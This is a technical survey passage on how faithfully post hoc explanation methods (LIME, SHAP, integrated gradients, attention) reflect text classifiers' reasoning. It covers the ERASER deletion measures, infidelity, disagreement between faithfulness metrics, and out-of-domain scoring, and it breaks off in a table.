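# Faithfulness of post hoc explanations for text classifiers, and flagging outputs that lack explanations

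## Text classifiers, explanations made afterwards, and what faithful means

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and people can't read the reason for a label from their millions of parameters. A post hoc explanation is produced after the prediction by a separate procedure, which leaves the trained model unchanged and estimates which parts of the text led to the label. The explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model did. Faithfulness is hard to establish because there is no independent record of the model's reasons to compare the explanation with, and an inaccurate explanation can still persuade readers. Some systems also use the quality of the explanation, for instance to decide whether to withhold a label.

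A text classifier is a function $f$ that maps a text $x$ to a probability for each class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Chrysostomou's doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, uses the example of a one-line film review, "What an amazing performance !!!". The classifier first splits the review into tokens, the units it computes with, which here are four words and a run of exclamation marks. Suppose it then gives the positive class a probability of 0.96. Most post hoc methods explain that probability with an attribution, a list that scores each token by how much it contributed. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens turns the attribution into a rationale, a subset of the text that serves as the reason for the label.

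### Four ways to score the words

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It represents the review as a row of ones and zeros that record which words are present. The full review is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and "What an amazing performance", without the exclamation marks, is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). LIME produces many such thinned-out texts by dropping words at random, runs the classifier on each, and notes the probability that comes back. It then fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the results by minimising

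$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

where $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros for the thinned-out text $z$, $D$ is the distance between that text and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the influence of distant texts fades. A limit on the number of words with a non-zero weight keeps the result short enough to read. The weights $w$ are the attribution. They describe the classifier only in the neighbourhood of this one review, and if its behaviour is far from linear even there, no choice of weights will describe it well.

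SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ tokens and $v(S)$ the classifier's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

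The bracket is the change in the output from adding $i$ to the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those tokens come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the tokens. The score is therefore the token's average contribution over all orderings.

For example, suppose "What", "an" and "performance" stay fixed, while "amazing" and "!!!" can each be present or absent. The probability of the positive class is 0.50 with neither, 0.70 with "amazing" alone, 0.80 with "!!!" alone and 0.96 with both. Adding "amazing" first raises the probability by 0.20, and adding it second raises it by 0.16, so its score is the average, 0.18. Adding "!!!" raises it by 0.30 or 0.26, so its score is 0.28. The two scores sum to 0.46, which equals the difference between 0.50 and 0.96. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods whose scores add up, only Shapley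 values have it while also giving absent features a score of zero and never lowering a feature's score when the model comes to depend on it more.

LIME's scores add up too, but it weights the perturbed texts by a rule of thumb that does not guarantee local accuracy. A linear fit that weighted the four versions of the review equally would give the same 0.18 and 0.28, but with a starting level of 0.51, so its total would be 0.97 for a review that the classifier scored at 0.96. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make a LIME-style regression return exact Shapley values and match the classifier on the full text and the empty one. Computing these values exactly requires every subset of the tokens, more than a million for a text of twenty, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of them.

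Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, does need access to the network. A neural classifier turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the output with respect to those numbers measures how strongly the probability responds to a tiny change in them. Taken at the review itself, the gradient can mislead. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit, although nothing else lifted the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

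$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The baseline represents the absence of any signal. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, and they approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. A token's score is the sum of the values for all the numbers in its embedding. The scores should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and if they don't, the approximation needs more points.

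SHAP and integrated gradients are each backed by a proof that no other method in some class meets a list of reasonable conditions, but the two can still disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller variable along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Attributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, take the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives it all to $x_2$ from (1, 0), because only $x_2$ changes along the way. Both results are correct for their baselines, so two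 attributions for the same review can conflict without either being wrong about the classifier. Sarpong and Commey conclude that attribution scores mean little unless they are reported with the baseline and the definition of an absent feature.

Some classifiers compute attention weights as part of making a prediction, so using them as an explanation takes no extra computation. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studies classifiers in which an encoder produces a vector $h_t$ for each token $t$. The network scores these vectors, converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to 1, and computes the class probability from the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. A token with a weight of 0.6 has most of the weight in that average, and many researchers have presented such weights as the reason for a prediction.

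Jain and Wallace illustrated their objection with a negative film review. Their classifier gave a large weight to "waste", in "what a waste of time", and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. They then built a very different set of weights that favoured words such as "was", passed it through the same network, and again got 0.01, although "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the substitute weights did not come from the trained model, because Jain and Wallace had set each weight independently of the parameters that compute it. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention may be one valid explanation among several, and that researchers have to test in each case whether it is.

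Their reply weakens the argument from substitute weights, but a simpler problem remains. The vector for "amazing" already contains information from the surrounding words by the time the network weights it, so a large $\alpha_t$ applies to the word in its context, not to the word alone. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a token can influence the output through the network's memory, which the attention weights don't capture. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to explain a prediction when other methods are designed to measure the importance of inputs.

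### Models that select first and classify second

None of these four methods guarantees that the classifier depended on the tokens with the highest scores. Select-then-predict models provide part of that guarantee by design. A selector picks a rationale from the text, and a separate classifier receives only that rationale. If the selector passes on only "amazing", the exclamation marks cannot reach the classifier.

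Chrysostomou traces how researchers have trained such models. Lei and colleagues (2016) trained both components together. Their selector gives each token a probability of being kept and samples a binary mask from these probabilities, while the training penalises masks that keep many tokens or scatter them across the text. Binary sampling makes training difficult, and accuracy varies widely between random initialisations. HardKuma, by Bastings and colleagues (2019), instead samples from a distribution through which gradients can pass. FRESH, by Jain and colleagues (2020), drops joint training. One model learns the task from whole texts, an attribution method extracts the tokens that score highest for that model, and a new model learns the task from those tokens alone.

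Select-then-predict models are usually somewhat less accurate than models trained on full texts. Their guarantee also covers only the classifier, not the selector. It is as hard to tell why the selector kept "amazing" as it is to explain an ordinary network's behavior, and if the selector processed the whole review, its choice may have depended on the exclamation marks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on how to evaluate explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other.

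### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's main complaint is that researchers often confuse an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In the calculation above, "!!!" contributes more to the classifier's confidence than "amazing" does, so "!!!" is a faithful rationale even though most readers would find it odd. Nearly everyone would be satisfied with "amazing", but that rationale would leave out the larger part of what moved the probability.

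A plausible explanation may have no connection with the model. Some systems include a text generator, trained on explanations written by people, that produces a fluent sentence to go with each label, with no guarantee that the sentence matches the computation behind the label. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case when the stakes are high. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and believes the model based its prediction on that reason.

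Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn which labels to trust and make better decisions, although every highlight was arbitrary. Correct labels are also unsuitable as a standard, because a faithful method has to explain the classifier's errors as accurately as its successes.

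Researchers can test for the consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have. One argument is that two models that always make the same predictions reason in the same way, so they should get the same explanations. Similarly, one model's explanations for similar texts with similar outputs should resemble each other. The most common tests in text classification assume instead that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently. On that assumption, deleting the important words should change the prediction, which is the idea behind the comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures. Jacovi and Goldberg record this assumption without endorsing it. It calls for caution, because in the two-token calculation "amazing" was worth 0.20 without the exclamation marks and 0.16 with them.

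Tests of this kind are much better at exposing failures than at certifying success. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always depart from the model on some texts, and a determined critic can find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to replace the verdict "faithful or not" with degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful on some texts but not on others. Any system that acts on the quality of its explanations needs estimates for individual texts, because a good average over thousands of reviews does not show whether the explanation for a particular review is sound.

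### Shortcuts and stability

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly, but LIME's explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. The explanation was useful because it showed these implausible words, whereas a method that favoured sensible-looking words would have hidden the classifier's flaw.

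The exclamation marks in the film review may be the same kind of shortcut. Both enthusiastic and furious reviewers use them freely, so a classifier that relies on them will fail on "What an appalling performance !!!".

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or alters the text slightly. LIME is open to doubt on the first count, since it draws its perturbed texts at random and two runs on one review can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because distant samples count for less. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) takes a less comfortable view and treats the uncertainty in LIME's explanations as something that users should not overlook. For altered inputs, Sarpong and Commey give a formal condition: there must be a constant $L$ such that

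$$\lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert \le L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that a small change in the input can cause only a proportionally small change in the scores. Text fits this condition badly. Words come in whole units, and exchanging "amazing" for "appalling" is a single edit that reverses the meaning, in which case the explanation ought to change. Stability is also no proof of faithfulness. A method that always gave the top score to the first word of a text would be perfectly stable and would carry no information about the classifier.

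### What a system can do with a poor explanation

Engineers have long given classifiers a way to decline a case, known as the reject option. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, write it as an addition to an ordinary classifier $h$. A function $r_h(x)$ measures how certain the classification of $x$ is, and a threshold $\theta$ sets the minimum:

$$h'(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } r_h(x) \ge \theta,\\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

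Their example is a mail filter that filters out messages it is sure are malicious, delivers those it is sure are harmless, and sends the rest to a person or delivers them with a warning. The component that makes this decision is called the rejector. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system still handles normally. If 150 of 1,000 reviews fall below the threshold, coverage is 85 per cent. Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. Whether it also leaves fewer errors among the accepted reviews depends on whether low scores go with mistakes.

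Artelt and colleagues score the certainty of the label, but their construction also works with a score for the quality of the explanation. This score might measure how closely LIME's linear model fits the classifier, how much the attribution changes between runs, or whether the top-scoring words are relevant to the class. It can distinguish cases that certainty cannot, since a classifier may assign a label with 0.96 certainty based on punctuation.

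When an explanation's faithfulness score is low, the system can withhold the label, leaving the text unlabelled unless a person decides. It can return the label with a warning, or keep the label and recompute the explanation with more samples or a different method. It can also return the label without an explanation, which spares the user a misleading reason but doesn't alert them to a problem unless they know what a missing explanation means. Only withholding reduces the number of labels the system delivers. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested versions of two of these responses in 2016. They proposed estimating the faithfulness of a LIME explanation from how well its linear model fits the perturbed texts. A developer could then show that estimate to the user or use it to choose a different kind of explanation.

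The right response depends on whether the classifier or the explanation is at fault. If "!!!" tops the list because the classifier relies on punctuation, the explanation is faithful but the label is suspect, and there is good reason to withhold or mark it. Recomputing the explanation until "amazing" came out on top would only replace a faithful explanation with a plausible one. But "!!!" may also top the list by an accident of LIME's sampling, in which case withholding the label may discard a correct answer. Both cases produce the same odd rationale, so a score for how sensible the highlighted words look cannot distinguish them without separate evidence of faithfulness.

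## How the ERASER benchmark tests an explanation by deleting words

Researchers usually test whether a text explanation is faithful by deleting the words it highlights and running the classifier again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the *ERASER* benchmark (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) around this idea, with a fixed set of datasets and measures for comparing explanation methods. Until then, research groups had used different data and measures, which made their results hard to compare.

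ERASER contains seven datasets, whose texts range from a single sentence to a full medical article.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | the yes-or-no answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
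| FEVER | whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | which of five answers to a commonsense question is right | 28 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

Every dataset comes with human rationales, the passages that annotators marked as supporting the correct label. Annotators agreed fairly well on what to mark, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.85 on FEVER. But many of the original rationales were incomplete because annotators had marked only enough evidence to justify the label. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people, including doctors for the medical articles, to mark all the evidence in some of the texts. The original rationales covered about 7 per cent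 of the words in the validation set of film reviews, compared with 19 per cent in 50 reviews with exhaustive marking. A typical review contains much more evidence than is needed to justify its label.

Comparing a method's rationale with a human one measures plausibility but not faithfulness, which needs separate measures. For plausibility, ERASER counts a method's passage as matching a human passage if the two share more than half of the words they cover together.

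### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $f_j(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the text that remains after deleting it. The two measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_j(x) - f_j(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_j(x) - f_j(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the probability lost by deleting the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the probability lost by deleting everything except the rationale, so lower is better, despite the name. Both use the same class $j$, even if the shortened text would get another label. Either value can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that deleting the rationale, which is supposed to support the prediction, raised the probability of $j$.

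Both formulas need a definite set of words. To get one from an attribution, an evaluator can keep as many of the highest-scoring words as human rationales contain on average in that dataset. The result then depends on a single cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over several. They take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens as rationales $r_1$ to $r_5$ and compute

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl[f_j(x) - f_j(x \setminus r_k)\bigr],$$

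where $|B| = 5$ is the number of cut-offs and $r_0$ is the empty rationale. They average sufficiency in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five deletions lower the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.68. The total is 1.50 and the average comprehensiveness is 1.50/6 = 0.25, since deleting nothing adds a sixth term of zero. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, leave out that term and divide by five, which gives 0.30 for the same explanation. Readers who compare figures from different papers need to check which version each one used.

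DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and explained it with attention weights, simple gradients, LIME and, for reference, random scores. LIME had the best results on both measures in six of the seven datasets. This may be partly because LIME also works by dropping words and recording the change in output. Whether gradients or attention did better often depended on the measure. Gradients had higher comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency in five, by small margins of 0.009 to 0.015.

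### How redundant words split the two measures

The disagreement can be much larger for a single text. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film is never dull and never slow" positive with a probability of 0.90 (all the probabilities here are invented). Rationale A consists of the two occurrences of "never", and rationale B is the phrase "never dull".

| Rationale | Probability after deleting it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
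|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "never", "never" | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| B: "never dull" | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A scores better on comprehensiveness (0.55 against 0.10), and B scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.02 against 0.30). The review praises the film twice, and either compliment is enough for the label. B is one whole compliment, "never dull", so the probability stays high when the classifier sees only B. Deleting B lowers the probability only slightly, because "never slow" is still there. A is the word "never" from each compliment. Deleting A leaves "The film is dull and slow", but the two instances of "never" on their own give the classifier little evidence for the label.

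The choice of measure would matter to a system that acts on these scores. If the system withheld labels whenever sufficiency was above 0.20, it would withhold this label when its explanation method returned A and deliver it when the method returned B. If it instead withheld labels whenever comprehensiveness was below 0.20, it would deliver the label with A and withhold it with B, even though the classifier and its label are the same in every case.

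Redundancy alone can produce the split, as a small model from Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, makes clear. It has four features, each present or absent, and the output

$$f(x) = 0.7\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\max(x_3, x_4),$$

where a feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so each maximum is 1 if at least one of its two features is present. With all four present the output is 1. Deleting $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers it to 0.3, so this pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.7, the highest that any two features can reach. Kept alone the pair gives 0.7, for a sufficiency of 0.3. The pair $x_1$ and $x_3$ has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because one feature from each bracket is all the model needs. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst in this model, because the other two features replace it completely. No pair is best on both measures.

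Real film reviews give similar results. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, used the top-scoring 10 per cent of words as the rationale. Their classifier's average confidence in its label was 77.7 per cent after they deleted those words and 85.8 per cent after they deleted all the others, so either part of the review was nearly enough for the prediction.

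Human rationales have the same problem. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a comment from a Wikipedia discussion that contained two personal attacks, but the annotator had marked only one. When the classifier was given only the marked words, it kept its full confidence that the comment was an attack, and deleting those words reduced its confidence by only 0.001. Across six datasets, Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often scored poorly on these measures. They also found more redundancy in their three text classification tasks than in three tasks that pair a document with a question or claim, so the problem is especially relevant to text classifiers.

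A classifier's default label can cause a similar split without any redundancy. The comment "makes sense. have a good one." contains no attack, so the annotator marked nothing and the rationale was empty. The classifier also labelled an empty text as harmless. Keeping only the empty rationale therefore lowered its confidence by only 0.029, which is a very good sufficiency score, while deleting the rationale changed nothing. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling both measures against the difference between the classifier's outputs on the full text and on an empty text.

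### Scores that depend on the model

Redundancy also limits how high or low a score can go. In the model above, Edin and colleagues deleted the features one at a time in every possible order and averaged the loss over the four steps. The highest possible comprehensiveness was 0.6 and the lowest possible sufficiency was 0.325. They then replaced "at least one" with "both", so that each bracket counts only if its two features are present together, and the limits rose to 0.925 and 0.65. The worst ordering in the second model therefore has a higher comprehensiveness (0.65) than the best ordering in the first (0.6).

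The same problem occurs in models without interaction between features. Edin and colleagues compared two linear models, for which the true contribution of each feature is known. The exact attributions were perfectly faithful for both models, but they scored 0.75 on comprehensiveness for the model that spread its weight over four features and 0.90 for the one that relied mainly on a single feature. On one dataset, the upper limit of comprehensiveness averaged 0.3 for one real language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first and rather poor for the second.

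Edin and colleagues propose reporting where a score lies between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every ordering of the words, so for longer texts they use a search that follows only the most promising orderings. Their correction changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, and they list eleven published studies that had compared uncorrected scores across models. The correction does not settle the choice between A and B, because both explain the same prediction and rescaling the scores for one text does not change their order.

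### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency look only at which words an explanation selects. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also takes account of the size of each score. If an attribution gives a word 0.20, deleting the word ought to lower the output by 0.20. Infidelity is the average squared error of such predictions:

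$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of scores and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the evaluator chooses. If ones and zeros record which words are present, deleting words means subtracting a 1 for each, and $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of their scores. The square brackets contain the actual fall in the output. Lower infidelity is better.

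An attribution's infidelity depends on the choice of $I$, as the review "What an amazing performance !!!" from the calculation of Shapley values shows. The Shapley scores were 0.18 for "amazing" and 0.28 for "!!!". Deleting "amazing" from the full review lowers the probability by 0.16 and deleting "!!!" lowers it by 0.26, so each score is off by 0.02 and the infidelity over single deletions is 0.0004. An attribution of 0.16 and 0.26 has an infidelity of zero over the same deletions. Deleting both tokens together lowers the probability by 0.46. The Shapley scores add up to exactly this amount, whereas the other scores add up to 0.42.

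Yeh and colleagues proved general results of this kind. When the changes to single features are extremely small, the attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. When each change removes one whole feature, the best attribution is the effect of deleting each feature on its own. When the changes remove subsets of features, with a particular weighting over all subsets, the best attribution is the Shapley values. If the only change is a jump from the input to a baseline, any attribution whose scores add up to the difference in output is optimal, including integrated gradients. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best.

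### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call this disagreement rank-non-equivalence. Two measures are rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model score and input, there are two explanations of the same output and each measure ranks a different one as more faithful. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent, using a four-feature model and three attributions. The table gives their numbers divided by 20, so that the full input has a probability of 1.

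| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each attribution scores better on one measure. The attribution in the top row gives exactly the loss from deleting each feature separately, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a probability of 0.05, because they are nearly useless without the others. One reversal is enough to meet the definition, so meeting it doesn't show how common reversals are. The ERASER results for gradients and attention are better evidence of that, because the two measures' whole-dataset averages ranked them in opposite orders in five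 of seven datasets.

Shanklin and colleagues then break each measure down into three choices. An evaluator has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each of them, and how to combine the assessments into one number. In their notation, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ of the input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr],$$

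where $s$ is the model's score for the predicted class, $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses each one and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the results. They reverse the sign where necessary so that higher is always better. Writing $x'$ for the altered input, four of the eight measures they analyse look like this:

| Measure | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | the text without the rationale | $s(x) - s(x')$ | none needed, as there is one comparison |
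| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | $s(x') - s(x)$ | none needed, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | inputs altered at random | minus the squared error of the predicted change | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | inputs with random sets of $n$ features replaced | the actual change, paired with the sum of the scores | correlation |

Each part of the scheme must meet certain conditions, because otherwise the scheme could fit anything. For example, the evaluator may not use the model's outputs to pick convenient comparisons, and the rewritten measure must rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original did. The averaged version of comprehensiveness differs from the simple one only in its comparisons, because it deletes several sets of words instead of one.

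### Does the disagreement discredit the measures?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of the disagreement: researchers might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but define it precisely in different ways, or try to measure the same quantity with methods that make different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second. Measurement error cannot explain the conflicting rankings in the table of A and B, because each score is calculated exactly from the classifier's outputs and more data would not make the two rankings agree. The measures also don't seem to rest on different concepts, since each one checks a statement about the model against the model's outputs.

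Highlighting "never dull" can mean either that the label depends on these words, which is nearly false in the invented example, or that these words are enough for the label, which is nearly true. The highlighting does not show which is meant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single but incompletely specified requirement. An explanation must make an accurate statement about the model, but the requirement leaves open what the statement is, which alternatives it covers and how strictly it must hold.

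On this view, an evaluator has to justify the missing choices from the setting. Shanklin and colleagues name three kinds of grounds: the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules on what it must disclose, and its purpose. A website that tells users which words to remove from a rejected comment is claiming that the rejection depends on those words, so comprehensiveness suits it better. Sufficiency is more relevant if a moderator sees only the highlighted excerpt and has to trust that the classifier needed nothing else. But in Shanklin and colleagues' case study of the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, the setting supported some choices and left others unresolved. Sarpong and Commey similarly consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of several conflicting attributions is correct.

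The argument against rival concepts is the weakest part of the case. The framework admits only measures that use the model's outputs, so all its measures naturally share that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must trace the computation inside the network has a rival concept of faithfulness, and would reject both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) draw a harsher conclusion in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, judging current measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They tested four measures, including infidelity and a relative of comprehensiveness, on decision trees. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of simple tests on single features, so anyone can read off which features it used. The researchers reasoned that, because the correct explanation is known, a sound measure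 has to give it a perfect score. None of the four did so on two collections of 52,000 artificial images, and the best was 30 per cent away from the expected value.

Their experiment is weaker evidence than that verdict suggests, even apart from its use of images instead of text. The linear models of Edin and colleagues show that a perfectly faithful explanation can score well below 1 on comprehensiveness, because the highest possible score depends on the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also had to choose how to define the "correct" explanation. They weighted each pixel on the tree's path by an impurity criterion, which reflects how well a test sorts the training examples. Such a weight need not equal the change in the output when that pixel changes, but infidelity checks whether the two match. The low scores may partly reflect a mismatch between what the explanation described and what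 the measure tested, as one would expect from Shanklin and colleagues' account.

Yet their account does not show that any particular measure works well, and if every conflict could be put down to a different choice, no conflict would count as evidence against a bad measure. Chan and colleagues tested the measures more directly. They paired explanations from methods such as LIME and integrated gradients with random scores for the same text, and counted how often each measure rated the real explanation as more faithful. With classifiers based on the language model BERT, comprehensiveness rated the real explanation higher in 77 per cent of pairs and sufficiency in 74 per cent, the two best results among six measures. They also needed only five runs of the classifier per text, against an average of 87 for the slowest measures. The test assumes that real explanations are usually more faithful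 than random ones, which is plausible but not proven. Even so, both measures rated the random scores at least as highly in about a quarter of pairs, so they are better suited to comparing methods over thousands of texts than to deciding whether to trust one explanation.

Chan and colleagues also found conflicts between measures on individual texts. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked last of four on sufficiency but first on a measure that counts how many top-scoring words must be deleted before the label changes. Sufficiency instead deletes everything except the top-scoring words. Hsia and colleagues point to a more serious weakness. Texts with missing words look unlike ordinary ones, so a developer can inflate a model's ERASER scores without improving its explanations.

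## Why deletion scores mislead on unfamiliar text

*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency often improved on text from a new source, even though classifiers are usually less accurate on such text. Random explanations often scored higher on the new text too, so the improvement was poor evidence of better explanations. A deletion score depends partly on how the classifier reacts to missing words, and that reaction varies with the source of the text, its date and the classifier.

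### Reviews from another domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras used six collections of reviews in two groups. The first group has two classes, positive and negative, and contains SST (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and Yelp (mostly restaurant reviews). The second adds a neutral class and contains Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a general language model, by training it further on labelled reviews from each collection separately. They then tested each classifier on its own collection (six in-domain tests) and on the other two in its group (twelve out-of-domain tests). The Yelp classifier had an F1 score (a measure of classification performance, here out of 100) of 96.9 on Yelp, 86.8 on SST and 88.6 on IMDB.

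The researchers explained the predictions with five attribution methods: attention weights, scaled attention, integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and DeepLift. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and input-times-gradient multiplies the input by the gradient of the output with respect to the input. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank reference input. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the researchers averaged over the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and rescaled the results against a blank text, as Carton and colleagues had proposed. They also reversed sufficiency so that higher is better on both measures.

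Chrysostomou and Aletras scored a random explanation, which ranks the words arbitrarily and so contains no information about the classifier. Its comprehensiveness was higher out of domain in ten of the twelve tests, compared with eight for DeepLift. When the classifier for musical instruments labelled pantry reviews, the random explanation scored 0.27, level with input-times-gradient and ahead of DeepLift (0.25) and attention (0.22).

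Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting an attribution method out of domain only if it scores above the random explanation, and treating a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. Scaled attention was the only method that beat the random explanation on both measures in all eighteen tests, and it also beat the other four methods every time.

### How the random score reverses a conclusion

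The random score measures how strongly the classifier reacts to losing randomly chosen words. Dividing an attribution's score by the random score gives a rough idea of how much the attribution's choice of words adds. The table gives this ratio for DeepLift's comprehensiveness.

| Trained on | Tested on | DeepLift | Random | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.56 | 0.09 |
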